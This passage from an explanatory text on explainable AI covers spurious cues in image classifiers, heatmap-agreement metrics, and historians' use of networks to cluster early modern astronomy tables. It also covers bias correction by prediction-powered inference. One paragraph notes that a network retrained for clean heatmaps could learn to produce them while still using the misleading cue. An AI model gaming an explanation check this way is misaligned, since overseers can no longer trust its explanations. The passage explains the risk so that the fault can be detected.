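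Some cues are hard to edit because they affect the whole image. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. To test for such cues, one can record the same object under two conditions, such as the same tissue slide on two scanners. Because the object stays the same, any consistent change in the score must come from the recording. The resizing method is also a recording condition, and changing it revealed that the defect detector needed noise.

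This test does not show which property of the recording affects the model, which could be sharpness, contrast or the edge of the frame. It also cannot reveal cues that stay the same under both conditions, such as a surgeon's ink around a mole. Passing shows only that the model does not rely on the differences between the conditions tested.

### Removing a cue from a classifier

Once researchers have confirmed a cue, they can collect better data and train again, but this is often too expensive. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* instead compares a layer's activity for images with and without the cue and finds the direction in which they differ. One version of the method then adds this direction to training images of all classes and retrains the network, so that the cue no longer predicts the class. Another does not change the weights, but removes the direction from the activity whenever the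 network runs.

How much useful information this removes depends on how well the direction isolates the cue. Suppose a layer represents each photograph by two numbers, one for the horse shape and one for the watermark. If every horse photograph has a watermark and no other photograph does, the average is (1, 1) for horse photographs and (0, 0) for the rest, so the difference is (1, 1). Removing that direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), and the network loses the horse shape along with the watermark. Comparing copies of the same photograph with and without the watermark gives a difference of (0, 1) instead. Removing that direction turns (1, 1) into (1, 0), which preserves the shape. Real layers mix features more than this, so some loss is likely even with matched copies.

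Pruning is an option when nobody has identified the cue. It weakens neurons that are almost inactive on a set of images whose explanations a person has checked, since a hidden cue may act through those neurons. But it can also weaken neurons that respond to legitimate features that are rare in the checked images. If those images show only brown horses, pruning may make the network worse at recognising white ones.

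*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods when data is very scarce and spurious cues are very strong. These conditions are common in medicine, and they make any correction fragile. If the cue matches the label in 98% of 200 training images, a method that learns from exceptions has only four images to learn from.

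After a repair, it is tempting to make a new heatmap and check that the cue has gone. A small example shows why this is not enough. Let $t$ again be the strength of the watermark, and let a network compute

$$z = 3t - 3\max(0,\, t - 1)$$

For a photograph with $t = 2$, the score is 6 − 3 = 3. The basic LRP rule gives the watermark a relevance of 6 through the first term and −6 through the second, for a total of zero, and assigns the whole score of 3 to the bias. The watermark is therefore blank in the heatmap, even though erasing it lowers the score from 3 to 0.

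Retraining a network to produce clean heatmaps rewards it for how the explanation looks, so it could learn to produce them while still relying on the misleading cue. The repaired model therefore has to go through the same tests that exposed the fault, on images not used in the repair. Its score should no longer change when someone adds or removes the cue, and its accuracy should not drop on images where the cue is absent or points to the wrong class.

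## Judging an unexpected feature: fault or finding

An intervention test can show that a network recognises pictures of machines by their roof tiles, but not whether this is a fault in the network or a fact about pictures of machines. To decide, someone has to compare the feature with what a person who knows the task would expect, then work out whether the model or the expectation is wrong.

### Measuring agreement with an expectation

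The simplest measure is the share of positive relevance that falls inside a region the user has marked. If $G$ is the set of marked pixels and $R_i^+$ is the relevance of pixel $i$ with negative values set to zero, then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} R_i^+}{\sum_i R_i^+}$$

Suppose a heatmap for "horse" gives 6 units of relevance to the horse, 2 to its rider, 4 to a source tag and −2 to the grass. A user who marks only the horse gets an agreement of 6/12, or 0.5. A user who also marks the rider, because they think a rider is fair evidence of a horse, gets 8/12, or 0.67, for the same heatmap.

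The size of the region matters too. If the horse fills half the photograph, an evenly spread heatmap would also score 0.5, but if the horse fills only a tenth, 0.5 is five times the score of an evenly spread heatmap.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call this kind of measure relevance mass accuracy. They designed it to test explanation methods on computer-generated pictures of coloured solids on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about one object, such as what a small sphere is made of. The background holds no information, so relevance there counts against the explanation method. Anyone who uses the same number to judge a model must assume that the heatmap is right. With real photographs, a low score is ambiguous. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) points out that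 when a heatmap looks implausible, it is hard to tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) proposes counting the pixels with positive relevance instead of adding up their relevance. Counting pixels can hide a small cue. If the horse's 6 units of positive relevance cover 3,000 pixels, the rider's 2 units cover 800 and the tag's 4 units cover 200, the horse has 75% of the positive pixels but only half of the positive relevance.

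*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) compares the features a person marked with the features an explanation method picked out as important. If a person marks 100 squares of an image, the method picks 40, and 30 are in both sets, then 75% of the picked squares are marked but only 30% of the marked squares are picked. Dividing the 30 shared squares by the 110 squares in at least one set gives 0.27. A score this low does not necessarily mean the classifier is at fault, because it can recognise a horse well from its head alone.

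These overlaps also depend on how many features the explanation method has to pick. Boggust and colleagues divided each skin lesion photograph into segments and took the five that most raised the score. If a lesion covers only two segments, at least three of the five must lie outside it, whatever features the model uses.

### Searching for confident predictions with low agreement

A measure of agreement lets a computer search a whole collection for suspicious predictions. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, did this with two photograph collections, PASCAL VOC and COCO. They looked for images that met three conditions:

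- the network was confident;
- the relevance did not fall on the object;
- the heatmap did well in an insertion test that started from a blurred image.

The last condition is there to exclude images where only the explanation had failed.

For the second condition, Li and colleagues checked whether the single most relevant pixel lay inside the object. In the examples they show, it never did. A ResNet50 network had correctly recognised a "person" from the horse or motorbike the person was riding, a tennis racket from the court, a baseball glove from the player's outfit and skis from the ski poles. They then looked at the network's errors and found that it had labelled a photograph of a motorbike with nobody on it "person", the mistake one would predict from the heatmaps.

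The search finds candidates with little effort, but the insertion test is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In one of the paper's own examples, the probability of "aeroplane" jumped from almost zero to almost one when the test added a few more pixels, so the result can depend heavily on how a network reacts to half-blurred images. The examples also do not show how common such predictions are.

### Whose expectation

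Most people would mark roughly the same region in a photograph of a horse, but in other tasks even specialists may not agree on what a model should use. In *Black Box Model Explanations and the Expectation of Human Interpretation*, Ribeiro Filho, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) studied a model that predicts whether a neighbourhood of Belém, Brazil, will have a homicide in the following month. Its 35 inputs are the month and the counts of 34 kinds of crime, and it is right about three times in four.

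Six public-security specialists each chose the ten inputs they thought most closely related to homicide. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues compared these choices with the top ten inputs from each of six explanation methods. The specialists' lists contained 16 different inputs in total and the methods' lists contained 21, with 12 in both sets. The researchers conclude that the explanations met 75% of the specialists' expectations.

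That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a random draw of 21 of the 35 inputs would include 9.6 of the experts' 16 on average, and 12 or more about 9% of the time. The pooled sets also include features with little support. Disturbing the peace counts as a feature the explanations identified because one of the six methods ranked it seventh.

The specialists hardly agreed with each other either. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.04, although one pair reached 0.99 and another −0.70. The explanation methods also disagreed, with no correlation above 0.4. The study therefore had no single expert expectation or model explanation to compare. Nine inputs, including theft, slander and traffic damage, appeared only in the methods' lists, and the researchers suggest that criminologists investigate them. They may be worth investigating, but they are weak leads because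 the methods disagreed.

### The right place for the wrong property

A network can get a perfect agreement score and still rely on the wrong feature, because a region has many properties. In the test by Arras and colleagues, the marked region is the same sphere whether the question is about its colour, its size or its material. If metal spheres happened to be blue, a network could answer the question about material from the colour, and all its relevance would still fall on the sphere. A horse classifier that responds to brown hair could score just as well on brown horses but fail on a white one.

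Boggust and colleagues found a real case of this in beer reviews. A model predicted how many stars a reviewer had given a beer's appearance, and annotators had marked the sentences about appearance. Some correct predictions rested on the single word "beautiful", which was inside the marked sentences, so the model needed only text that annotators had marked as relevant. But "beautiful" is general praise, and a researcher who examined the results objected that such words should not be enough to separate appearance from the other aspects that reviewers rate, such as taste and aroma.

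Finding such faults requires keeping the region the same and changing the property, for instance by recolouring the horse or replacing "beautiful" with a word that describes only the beer's colour.

### Scaffolding and roof tiles

Historians of science have treated an unexpected feature as a discovery. El-Hajj, Eberle and colleagues wanted to know what defines a mathematical instrument in early modern books (*Explainability and transparency in the realm of digital humanities*, 2023). The usual definitions are vague because they have to cover globes, sundials, quadrants and surveying rods. The researchers hoped to use a network trained to recognise such instruments to find something the illustrations had in common.

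Most of their material came from a collection of more than 350 textbooks based on the *Tractatus de Sphaera*, an introduction to astronomy by the thirteenth-century scholar Johannes de Sacrobosco. Their first network only had to distinguish pages with instruments from pages without illustrations. It learned to detect illustrations of any kind, so its heatmaps were not useful. They then added two more classes, scientific illustrations and machines, for a total of 5,879 pages.

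The new network used VGG-16 for its representations, and the researchers trained only the classifying layers, on 80% of the pages. Its accuracy on the test pages was 0.96, and its F1 score ranged from 0.89 for instruments to 1.0 for machines. The researchers made their heatmaps with LRP.

| Class | Pages | Where most of the relevance lay |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical instruments | 657 | Graduated scales and their numbers, sometimes stands |
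| Machines | 352 | Scaffolding, poles, tiles, some mechanical parts |
| Scientific illustrations | 1,870 | No clear pattern |
| Other pages | 3,000 | Left out of the analysis |

One might expect scales on a measuring instrument, and the network's errors suggest that it relies on them to identify instruments. One diagram of the round Earth included a finely divided ring to show the hours, and the network labelled it an instrument. A drawing of a Jacob's staff, a rod for measuring distances, had no scale, and the network labelled it a machine.

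The results for machines were more surprising. In a picture of a machine for striking gold medals, much of the relevance lay on the frame that held the gears and little on the gears. El-Hajj and colleagues suggest that gears were poor evidence of a machine because they are round and the astronomical diagrams are full of circles. In other pictures, the relevance lay on regularly spaced lines, such as floor tiles, roof tiles and blocks of stone. The historians concluded that artists had placed machines in realistic surroundings so that readers could judge their size against familiar objects. They also changed their question. In their view, the heatmaps revealed more about the conventions for drawing machines and instruments than about what these objects were.

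The way the researchers collected the pages suggests a rival explanation. The instruments and scientific illustrations came from the astronomy textbooks, while the machine pages came from four other books, by Besson, Branca, Ramelli and Zonca. Anything those four books share, such as a style of engraving or a page layout, would therefore identify a machine. Dense, regular lines could be a habit of a few engravers. The perfect F1 score fits this explanation as well as the historians'. The researchers evened out the brightness, contrast and resolution of the scans, but that would not remove differences in how the pictures were drawn or printed.

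Two kinds of page would separate the explanations.

| Test page | If the network recognises how people drew machines | If the network recognises the four books |
|---|---|---|
| Machine from an astronomy textbook | Machine | Some other class |
| Page without a machine from one of the four books | Some other class | Machine |

The paper already contains a hint of each outcome. The astronomy textbooks often show a lathe for making spheres, and the network consistently labelled it an instrument. That would be expected if the network recognised the books, but the historians point out that the lathe also has no cogs or poles. The Jacob's staff also came from the astronomy textbooks, but the network called it a machine, so the source cannot explain everything. A proper test would need many such pages. Training on three of the machine books and testing on the fourth would be easier but less decisive,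 since all four may share a style.

Even if the network passed, the historical claim would need other evidence. The network learned what separates machines from the other three classes, and scaffolding might be useless for telling machines from, say, pictures of buildings. El-Hajj and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions depend heavily on the collection. Without using heatmaps, historians could test whether the convention was real by counting tiles and scaffolding in machine books that the network never saw and comparing the result with other illustrations of the period.

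### Three verdicts on a mismatch

Once tests have confirmed that a model uses an unexpected feature, that feature may turn out to be an irrelevant cue, or it may be valid evidence that people did not know about or had not thought to use. The expectation may also have been mistaken, for example because someone marked the wrong region. The work of Boggust and colleagues includes a possible example of each of these three cases.

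| Verdict | Candidate | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant cue | Artefacts in photographs of skin lesions, present only in benign cases | The link to the label comes from how people collected the data, or breaks down where the model will be used |
| Valid but unfamiliar evidence | Skin beyond the visible edge of a lesion | The feature still predicts the label in independently collected data, after allowing for known differences in how people took the pictures |
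| Mistaken expectation | Beer reviews with incomplete or wrong annotations | People who have not seen the explanation mark the same input again and correct the original |

The first two candidates came from a half-hour session in which a dermatologist examined a melanoma classifier with a balanced accuracy of 82%. In some photographs, the classifier relied on artefacts that appeared only in the benign images of the collection. In a clinic, the same artefacts would also appear next to malignant lesions, so relying on them is clearly a fault. The dermatologist tolerated a few such cases but said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were.

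The dermatologist reacted differently when the classifier used the lesion together with the skin around it. Cancer cells can extend beyond the pigmented area, so the model might have detected changes too subtle for a doctor to see, but nobody tested this. The surrounding skin also shows lighting, framing and any marks a doctor has made, which may differ between malignant and benign cases. One could hide the surrounding skin in photographs from another clinic and see whether accuracy falls. If it does, tissue samples from beyond the pigmented area could show whether the relevant areas contain cancer cells.

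Deciding that people's expectations were wrong, rather than the model, requires particular care because it is a convenient excuse for a faulty model. If annotators look at a heatmap and then decide that the highlighted words were relevant after all, their agreement with the heatmap will improve even though no one has learned anything.

Whether an unexpected feature counts as a fault can also depend on how the model is used. One of the image classifiers that Boggust and colleagues studied recognised streetcars partly by the rails. Relying on rails is sensible for sorting holiday photographs, but not for a system that has to notice a streetcar in a depot or on a lorry.

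### Predictive features that people cannot recognise

The strongest case that unfamiliar evidence can be valid comes from research on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute them to *non-robust features*, which are patterns in the data that predict the label well but are easy to disturb and make no sense to people.

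In one experiment, the researchers altered, for example, a photograph of a dog until a network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They trained a new network only on images altered and labelled in this way. To a person, nearly every label was wrong, yet the new network did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. In another experiment, the researchers removed non-robust features from the training images. The resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate.

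This is good evidence that a feature can be useful without being familiar, and that requiring familiar features can reduce accuracy. It does not show that the features are valid. The ordinary photographs in the test came from the same collections as the training data, so a watermark would also count as useful in that test.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are small patterns entangled with ones people recognise, while others are artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples use no feature of the data and only exploit blind spots in one model's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the original interpretation more directly, noting that researchers had extracted the non-robust features from models trained with labels. If these features help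 only models trained that way, they may reflect the training method more than the objects in the images.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether people would use a model's unexpected features themselves if they could recognise them. They would probably use a faint texture in an animal's fur, but they would not use a trace left by image compression, however well it predicted the label.

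People who want models to rely on the same reasons as experts have a practical argument. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, write that in high-stakes fields, experts need to check predictions against established knowledge. Experts can also foresee failures when a model's reason is familiar to them. A doctor who knows that a model judges a lesion by its border can guess that it will do worse when hair covers the border, but nobody can make such a guess when the model relies on a pattern that looks like noise. If the model uses non-robust features, a change too small to notice can also reverse its answer.

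The opposing argument is that experts' reasons are an unreliable standard for judging a model's features. The six specialists in Belém could not agree on what predicts homicide. A model limited to expected features could never have drawn attention to the skin around a lesion. Accepting only familiar features would rule out the discoveries that make such models interesting to scientists.

The second side is right that an unfamiliar feature can be valid. But it needs more evidence, because a new pattern is supported only by the dataset, while a doctor's knowledge of lesions rests on many patients outside it. Independent data can provide that evidence. When nobody has such data, as with a rare disease recorded at a single hospital, it is reasonable to require the model to use features that experts already trust. And when someone has a motive to tamper with the input, even a valid feature may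 be too brittle to rely on.

### Confirmation bias in reading heatmaps

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. People are prone to it when reading heatmaps because they usually look at a few, one at a time, and interpret them by eye. Relevance on the horse seems to need no further checking, and a person who trusts the model can usually think of a reason for relevance that falls somewhere odd.

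The researcher who examined the beer reviews had skimmed the same data before, in a long unsorted file, and had never noticed a wrong annotation. The researcher found several once the software had grouped the reviews in which the model's words and the marked words did not overlap. Sorting all the cases by agreement makes people look at the ones they would otherwise pass over. But the researcher also took the many reviews with high agreement as a sign that the explanation method worked, and that group included the predictions based on "beautiful".

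The historians' interpretation of the machines is open to the same doubt. They explained the low relevance of the gears by the circles in other pictures, and the high relevance of the tiles by the artists' wish to show scale. Both explanations are plausible, but high relevance on the gears would have been even easier to explain. The historians also described a third drawing convention, the unrealistic proportions between objects such as a globe and a nearby tree. This convention may well be real, but they acknowledged that the heatmaps did not highlight it, and it came from their own reading of the pictures.

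Agreement between several explanation methods offers only limited protection. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues show methods side by side so that users can see where they conflict, and they warn that agreement does not make a model correct, fair or causally valid. All three experts who tried the display said it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but the study did not measure whether their trust became more accurate.

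A better safeguard is to write down the expectation first. To avoid this bias, Ribeiro Filho and colleagues had their specialists choose features before seeing any explanations. Researchers who hope to make a discovery can go further and divide their material. They can look for patterns in the heatmaps of some books, then write down what they expect to find in the others before looking at them.

Researchers can also test the people who interpret the heatmaps. Suppose historians received a mix of heatmaps, some from the real network and some from one trained on shuffled labels, without knowing which were which. If they found equally convincing drawing conventions in both kinds, their interpretations would be weak evidence of what the real network had learned.

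## Research results that depend on a model's scores

The historians who studied pictures of machines drew their conclusions from heatmaps, but a larger study of the same astronomy textbooks relied on the model's scores. A network rated the similarity of thousands of pages of numbers, and historians used the ratings to trace how mathematical knowledge spread through Europe. If the network had matched pages by their printed borders, the ratings would still have produced clusters and trends, but these would have reflected printers' habits.

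### Ten thousand pages of tables

In *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023), Eberle, Büttner and colleagues studied 359 editions of textbooks related to Sacrobosco's *Tractatus de Sphaera*, printed between 1472 and 1650. Universities across Europe required first-year students to learn this material, so the books give a good idea of what educated people knew. About 10,000 of the 76,000 pages contain tables of numbers, such as the sun's position on each day of the year. Before algebraic formulas became common, people usually wrote mathematical relations as tables. Historians can trace a piece of mathematics from city to city by finding which books contain the same table.

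Only an expert can decide whether two tables are the same. Oronce Finé, the French royal mathematician, published a one-page table of the sun's declination, its angular distance from the celestial equator. The Jesuit Christophorus Clavius published a nine-page table, which is longer because it lists values for every twelfth of a degree, while Finé's lists them only for whole degrees. Only every twelfth value in Clavius's table has a counterpart in Finé's, and even those differ. For the first degree, Finé gives 23 minutes and 22 seconds, and Clavius gives 24 minutes. Rounding Finé's value would give 23, so the two tables must come from separate calculations.

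The 9,793 table pages form nearly 48 million pairs. At one minute per pair, a historian would need about 400 working years to compare them all, so nobody could label enough pairs to train a similarity model or to test one in the usual way.

### Counting pairs of digits

Labelling single digits is much easier, so the researchers built a network whose first part finds digits on a page. This part is a small convolutional network that outputs ten maps, one for each digit from 0 to 9, with high values wherever that digit appears. The researchers trained it on about 2,500 numbers that they had marked by hand, and it recognised about 96% of single digits.

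They also trained the model on patches of text and drawings so that it would learn to ignore everything except digits. On fully annotated pages, this reduced the share of its activity that fell outside the digits from almost 60% to 9%.

The second part has no trained weights. To find a pair of digits such as 25, it shifts the map for 5 sideways by the usual distance between two digits, then takes the smaller of the two maps' values at each position. With $a_j$ as the map for digit $j$ and $\tau$ as the shift, the map for the pair $jk$ is

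$$a_{jk} = \max_{\tau}\, \min\{a_j,\ \tau(a_k)\}$$

If the map for 2 has a value of 0.9 at some position and the shifted map for 5 has 0.8 there, the pair 25 gets 0.8. If there is no 5, the pair gets zero. Printers spaced their digits differently, so the network computes this score with shifts of 8 and 10 pixels and keeps the larger one. The network can detect 25 even if that pair never occurred in the training data.

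The network then counts how often each of the 100 possible pairs and each of the ten digits standing alone occurs on the page. These 110 counts represent the page. They do not depend on where a number appears, so the same table gets similar counts in a different layout.

To test the counts, the researchers marked every digit on 11 pages and calculated the correlation between the true counts and the network's. They did the same for text-recognition software trained on Latin books.

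| Digit pairs on the page | Digit-pair network | Text-recognition software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 150 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 150 to 300 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| More than 300 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

The network did best on the pages with the most numbers, where the software failed. The average correlation across the 11 pages was 0.871, with a standard deviation of 0.166. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, a spread that large means at least one page scored below about 0.71. The researchers tested few pages and chose them for variety, not at random, so the test cannot show how common such low scores are among the other 10,000 pages.

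*Historical insights at scale* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, reports a second test that is closer to the real task. It used 71 expert-identified pages from tables of the sun's position in the zodiac. The researchers used half of the pages as examples and assigned each of the others to the group of its nearest neighbour. They measured purity, roughly the share of pages grouped with pages of the same content.

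| Representation | Purity |
|---|---|
| Counts of digit pairs | 90% |
| Total activity of the digit-pair maps | 81% |
| Counts of single digits | 78% |
| VGG-16 | 64% |

Each round had only about 35 test pages, so the figures are uncertain by several points, but the gap between the digit-pair network and VGG-16 is too large to be due to chance.

### What one inspected pair can establish

The researchers had found a problem with VGG-16 before they ran these tests. In their 2020 paper on BiLRP, Eberle and colleagues took two tables that they knew had the same content and traced each network's similarity score back to the pages. The digit-pair network matched the same digits across the two pages, even when they were in different places. VGG-16 did not distinguish between different pairs of digits, and part of its similarity score came from the table borders. The researchers stress that a single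 pair of tables was enough to show which network was better for this task, whereas comparing scores alone would have needed much more data.

In a supplementary note to the 2023 preprint, Eberle and colleagues repeat the check and make a stronger claim. They report that VGG-16's similarity score was about as high as the digit-pair network's, but rested "predominantly" on irrelevant matches such as borders and other geometric shapes. They conclude that high prediction scores do not necessarily reflect agreement with user expectations.

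"Part" and "predominantly" are different claims, and neither includes a percentage. The explanations may not be comparable either. The 2020 paper used the gamma rule in most layers of VGG-16, while the preprint's methods section names the basic rule, which tends to give noisier results in deep networks. We can safely say that borders contributed to VGG-16's score for these tables, but we can't say how much.

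One pair is enough to refute a general claim. If VGG-16 matched borders once, its similarity scores do not always depend on numbers alone. But one pair without a fault is much weaker evidence that a model is sound. If someone inspects $n$ randomly chosen pairs and finds no faults, the share of faulty pairs could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Random pairs inspected, none faulty | Share of faulty pairs could be as high as |
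|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even the first row is too favorable here, because the researchers chose their pair deliberately. Drawing from all 48 million pairs would not be much better, since most pages have little in common. It would be better to draw pairs of pages that the model puts in the same cluster, because the historical results depend on those pages.

Deliberately chosen pairs of pages can also be useful if they separate the possible features. A model that relies on the numbers should give a high similarity score to two pages with the same numbers and different borders, and a low score to two pages with different numbers and the same borders.

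The evidence for the digit-pair network comes from more than one pair. A border can affect the network's score only if the first part mistakes a piece of the border for a digit. The 9% of activity outside the digits puts a rough limit on how much this happens. The purity test supports the same conclusion. The argument has one small gap, because the BiLRP explanation is for a version of the network that adds up the activity in each map, while the best-performing version counts separate peaks. Both versions use the same maps, so the explanation probably holds for both.

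VGG-16's purity of 64% confirms that it is a poor choice for these tables, but does not show that borders are the reason.

### From clusters to historical claims

To study how the tables changed over time, Eberle and colleagues sorted the pages into 1,500 clusters and measured variety by *entropy*. If $p_k$ is the share of pages in cluster $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

They calculated the entropy for samples of 80 pages from around the same year. If all 80 pages belong to different clusters, the entropy is 4.38. If 40 belong to one cluster and the other 40 are each in a cluster of their own, it is 2.54. Low entropy therefore means that printers were repeating the same tables.

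For pages with many numbers, entropy fell sharply in the early 1550s. The researchers traced the fall to five printings of one work by Finé between 1551 and 1555, and it disappeared when they removed these books. The fall appeared with most of the settings they tried, but not with only 100 clusters or a very wide time window. The historians attribute it to the book trade, where a printer's exclusive right to a new book usually lasted only a few years. Printers therefore profited from filling the market quickly, sometimes by reissuing old sheets with a new title page.

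This finding is reliable because anyone can open the five books and see that they repeat each other. But it is weak evidence of which features the network used. All five came from the same Paris printer and probably looked alike, so a network that matched borders might have produced the same fall in entropy.

Comparisons between cities depend much more on the feature. Eberle and colleagues compared each city's entropy with the maximum possible for the number of table pages printed there. Wittenberg and Frankfurt had the most repetitive output. In Frankfurt, 13 of the 17 editions were reprints of just two. The researchers suggest that political control of education after the Reformation kept the content uniform in Wittenberg.

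If the clusters had come from VGG-16 instead, a city where a few printers all used the same style of border would also have had low entropy, and political control would have seemed just as good an explanation. Because they came from the digit-pair network, it is reasonable to believe that Wittenberg's tables really were uniform. The historians' evidence for the cause of that uniformity comes from elsewhere, including what they know about the reformers' close supervision of the university's curriculum.

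Another result concerns climate zones, the bands into which geographers divided the inhabited world by the length of the longest day. The ancient system had seven zones, and a later one had 24. The newer table spread mostly in books that also printed the older one, rather than replacing it. The historians also identified a rarer table with nine zones, which extended the old system just far enough north to include Wittenberg. The preprint reports 117 tables with seven zones, 26 with nine and 81 with 24.

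Here the network found candidates, and an expert then corrected the list. Pages that the network wrongly matched would therefore have done little harm, but pages it missed are a bigger risk, because the expert would have had to find them some other way.

The sun tables show that a network can use exactly the numbers researchers want it to use and still miss a difference that matters to them. There are two versions of the tables, one for the sixteenth century and one for the time of the ancient poets. Students used the second to date events in classical texts. The versions differ mainly by a shift of one column against another. Because their digit counts are almost the same, the network treats them as one table, and historians had to separate them by reading.

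The study's broadest claim is that competition between institutions, above all the French royal chair of mathematics and the Jesuits' college in Rome, drove the spread of mathematical astronomy. Shared tables are evidence that authors used the same material, but they are weak evidence of the authors' motives. The preprint based this claim partly on a two-dimensional map of all the pages, on which 40 editions with similar tables, 36 of them by just four authors, lay close together. It also stated that the method made it possible to draw historical conclusions without looking at the individual tables. The published version, however, uses such maps only to guide exploration and says that historians must test the resulting hypotheses by their established methods.

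### How a border can become a trend

A classifier that relies on the wrong feature can lead researchers to a wrong result. Suppose historians want to know whether pictures of instruments became more common between two periods. In fact, 20% of the pages from each period show an instrument. The historians train a classifier on pages with instruments from a library whose scans have a dark border, and pages without instruments from a library whose scans have none. The classifier learns to detect the border, and it is right about every held-out page from the same collection.

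The historians then apply the classifier to 10,000 pages from each period. In this larger collection, the border is unrelated to the content. It appears on 30% of the scans from the first period and 60% of those from the second, because the first library owns more of the later books. The classifier flags exactly the pages with the border, so the historians report that the share of pages with pictures of instruments doubled from 30% to 60%.

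The large collection makes the mistake more convincing. With 10,000 pages, the standard error of each share is about half a percentage point, so the doubling seems far too large to be due to chance. More pages would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 20%.

A more accurate model can also create a false trend. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the instruments in both periods but wrongly flags 2% of the other pages in the first period and 10% in the second, perhaps because the later scans are darker. Its accuracy is then 96.4% in the first period and 90% in the second. By its labels, the share of instruments rises by about a third, from 19.6% to 26%, even though the true share is 20% in both periods.

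If the error rates are the same in both periods, the classifier makes a real change look smaller. Suppose the true share rises from 20% to 40%, and in both periods the classifier finds 80% of the instruments and wrongly flags 10% of the other pages. Its estimates are 24% and 38%, so a rise of 20 points appears as 14. Someone measuring a trend needs to know whether the error rates also changed, which overall accuracy does not show.

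### Correcting the estimate with hand labels

The historians can correct their result without finding out about the border. They draw 200 pages at random from each period and label them by hand. In a typical sample from the first period, 40 pages show an instrument and the classifier flags 60. It therefore overstates the share by 10 percentage points, and subtracting these from its estimate of 30% gives 20%. In a typical sample from the second period, 40 pages show an instrument and the classifier flags 120. The overstatement is 40 points, so the corrected share is again 20% and no longer doubles between the periods.

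*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. It gives valid confidence intervals for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients without any assumptions about the model that supplied the predictions. The intervals are narrower when the predictions are better.

With a bad model, however, the basic correction can be worse than ignoring the model. In the example, the corrected shares have standard errors of about 4.3 points in the first period and 4.5 in the second, while the 200 hand labels alone would give 2.8. The border is unrelated to the instruments, so including the classifier's answers only adds noise.

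A tuned version of the method avoids this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which credits it to a second paper from 2023, gives the formula

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{U} \sum_{i=1}^{U} g_i + \frac{1}{L} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \left(Z_j - \lambda g_j\right)$$

The first sum covers the $U$ pages without a hand label, where $g_i$ is the model's answer for page $i$. The second covers the $L$ pages with a hand label $Z_j$. The model's average answer is added once and subtracted once, so its bias cancels for any fixed $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the correction in the example, and setting it to 0 leaves only the hand labels.

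When $U$ is very large, the best $\lambda$ is the covariance between the hand labels and the model's answers, divided by the variance of the answers. For the border classifier this $\lambda$ is zero, and using it brings the standard error back to 2.8 points.

An accurate model can greatly reduce the number of hand labels needed. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of the pages and misclassifies 3.2% of all pages, with as many misses as false alarms. Even with $\lambda = 1$, the standard error falls to about 1.3 percentage points. Reaching that standard error with hand labels alone would take 1,000 labels instead of 200.

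The method works only if the hand-labelled pages are a random sample of the pages in question. If the historians labelled only scans without a border, the classifier would flag none of them while 20% showed an instrument. They would conclude that the classifier understates the share by 20 points, and would wrongly raise the shares from 30% and 60% to 50% and 80%. If they labelled pages from the first period only and subtracted 10 points from both shares, they would still report a rise from 20% to 50%.

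Prediction-powered inference also does not show which features a model used. A classifier that responds to borders can need the same correction as one that makes random mistakes. Someone who only wants to know how common instruments were can accept that. But the correction applies only to the average, so mislabeled pages keep their wrong labels. A historian who used the classifier to choose pages to read would still get many that it selected for their borders, and anyone who applied it to a third period would need new hand labels.

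### Labels from language models

Social scientists face this problem when they use language models to label texts, such as by political ideology, and then test hypotheses on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often such tests lead to wrong conclusions. The researchers collected more than 13 million labels from 18 models for 37 tasks and used them to test 2,361 realistic hypotheses.

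The risk of a wrong conclusion varied widely by task, from about 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some model configurations classifying ideology or the framing of an issue. Neither careful prompts nor high accuracy on the labelling task prevented wrong conclusions. This matches the example of the invented classifier, which was at least 90% accurate and still produced a false trend.

Researchers also have a lot of freedom in choosing a model and prompt, and their choice can change the result. At least one tested combination of model and prompt gave a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and at least one missed the effect for 98.1% of those with a real one. These figures show for how many hypotheses someone could get a wrong result, either by searching through the options or by picking an unlucky one in good faith. They do not show that most published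 studies of this kind are wrong.

The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer labelling mistakes. Even a low error rate can produce a false difference between the groups a study compares, though, if the mistakes are distributed differently in each group. This can happen when a model judges ideology partly by topic and the topics differ between the groups. Comparing the model's labels with human labels on a random sample from each group would reveal the problem.

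### Leakage in published research

In much scientific work, the model's accuracy is itself the result. A paper may argue that civil wars are predictable because a model predicts them well. Such claims often fail because of *leakage*, meaning the model had information during training that it would not have in real use.

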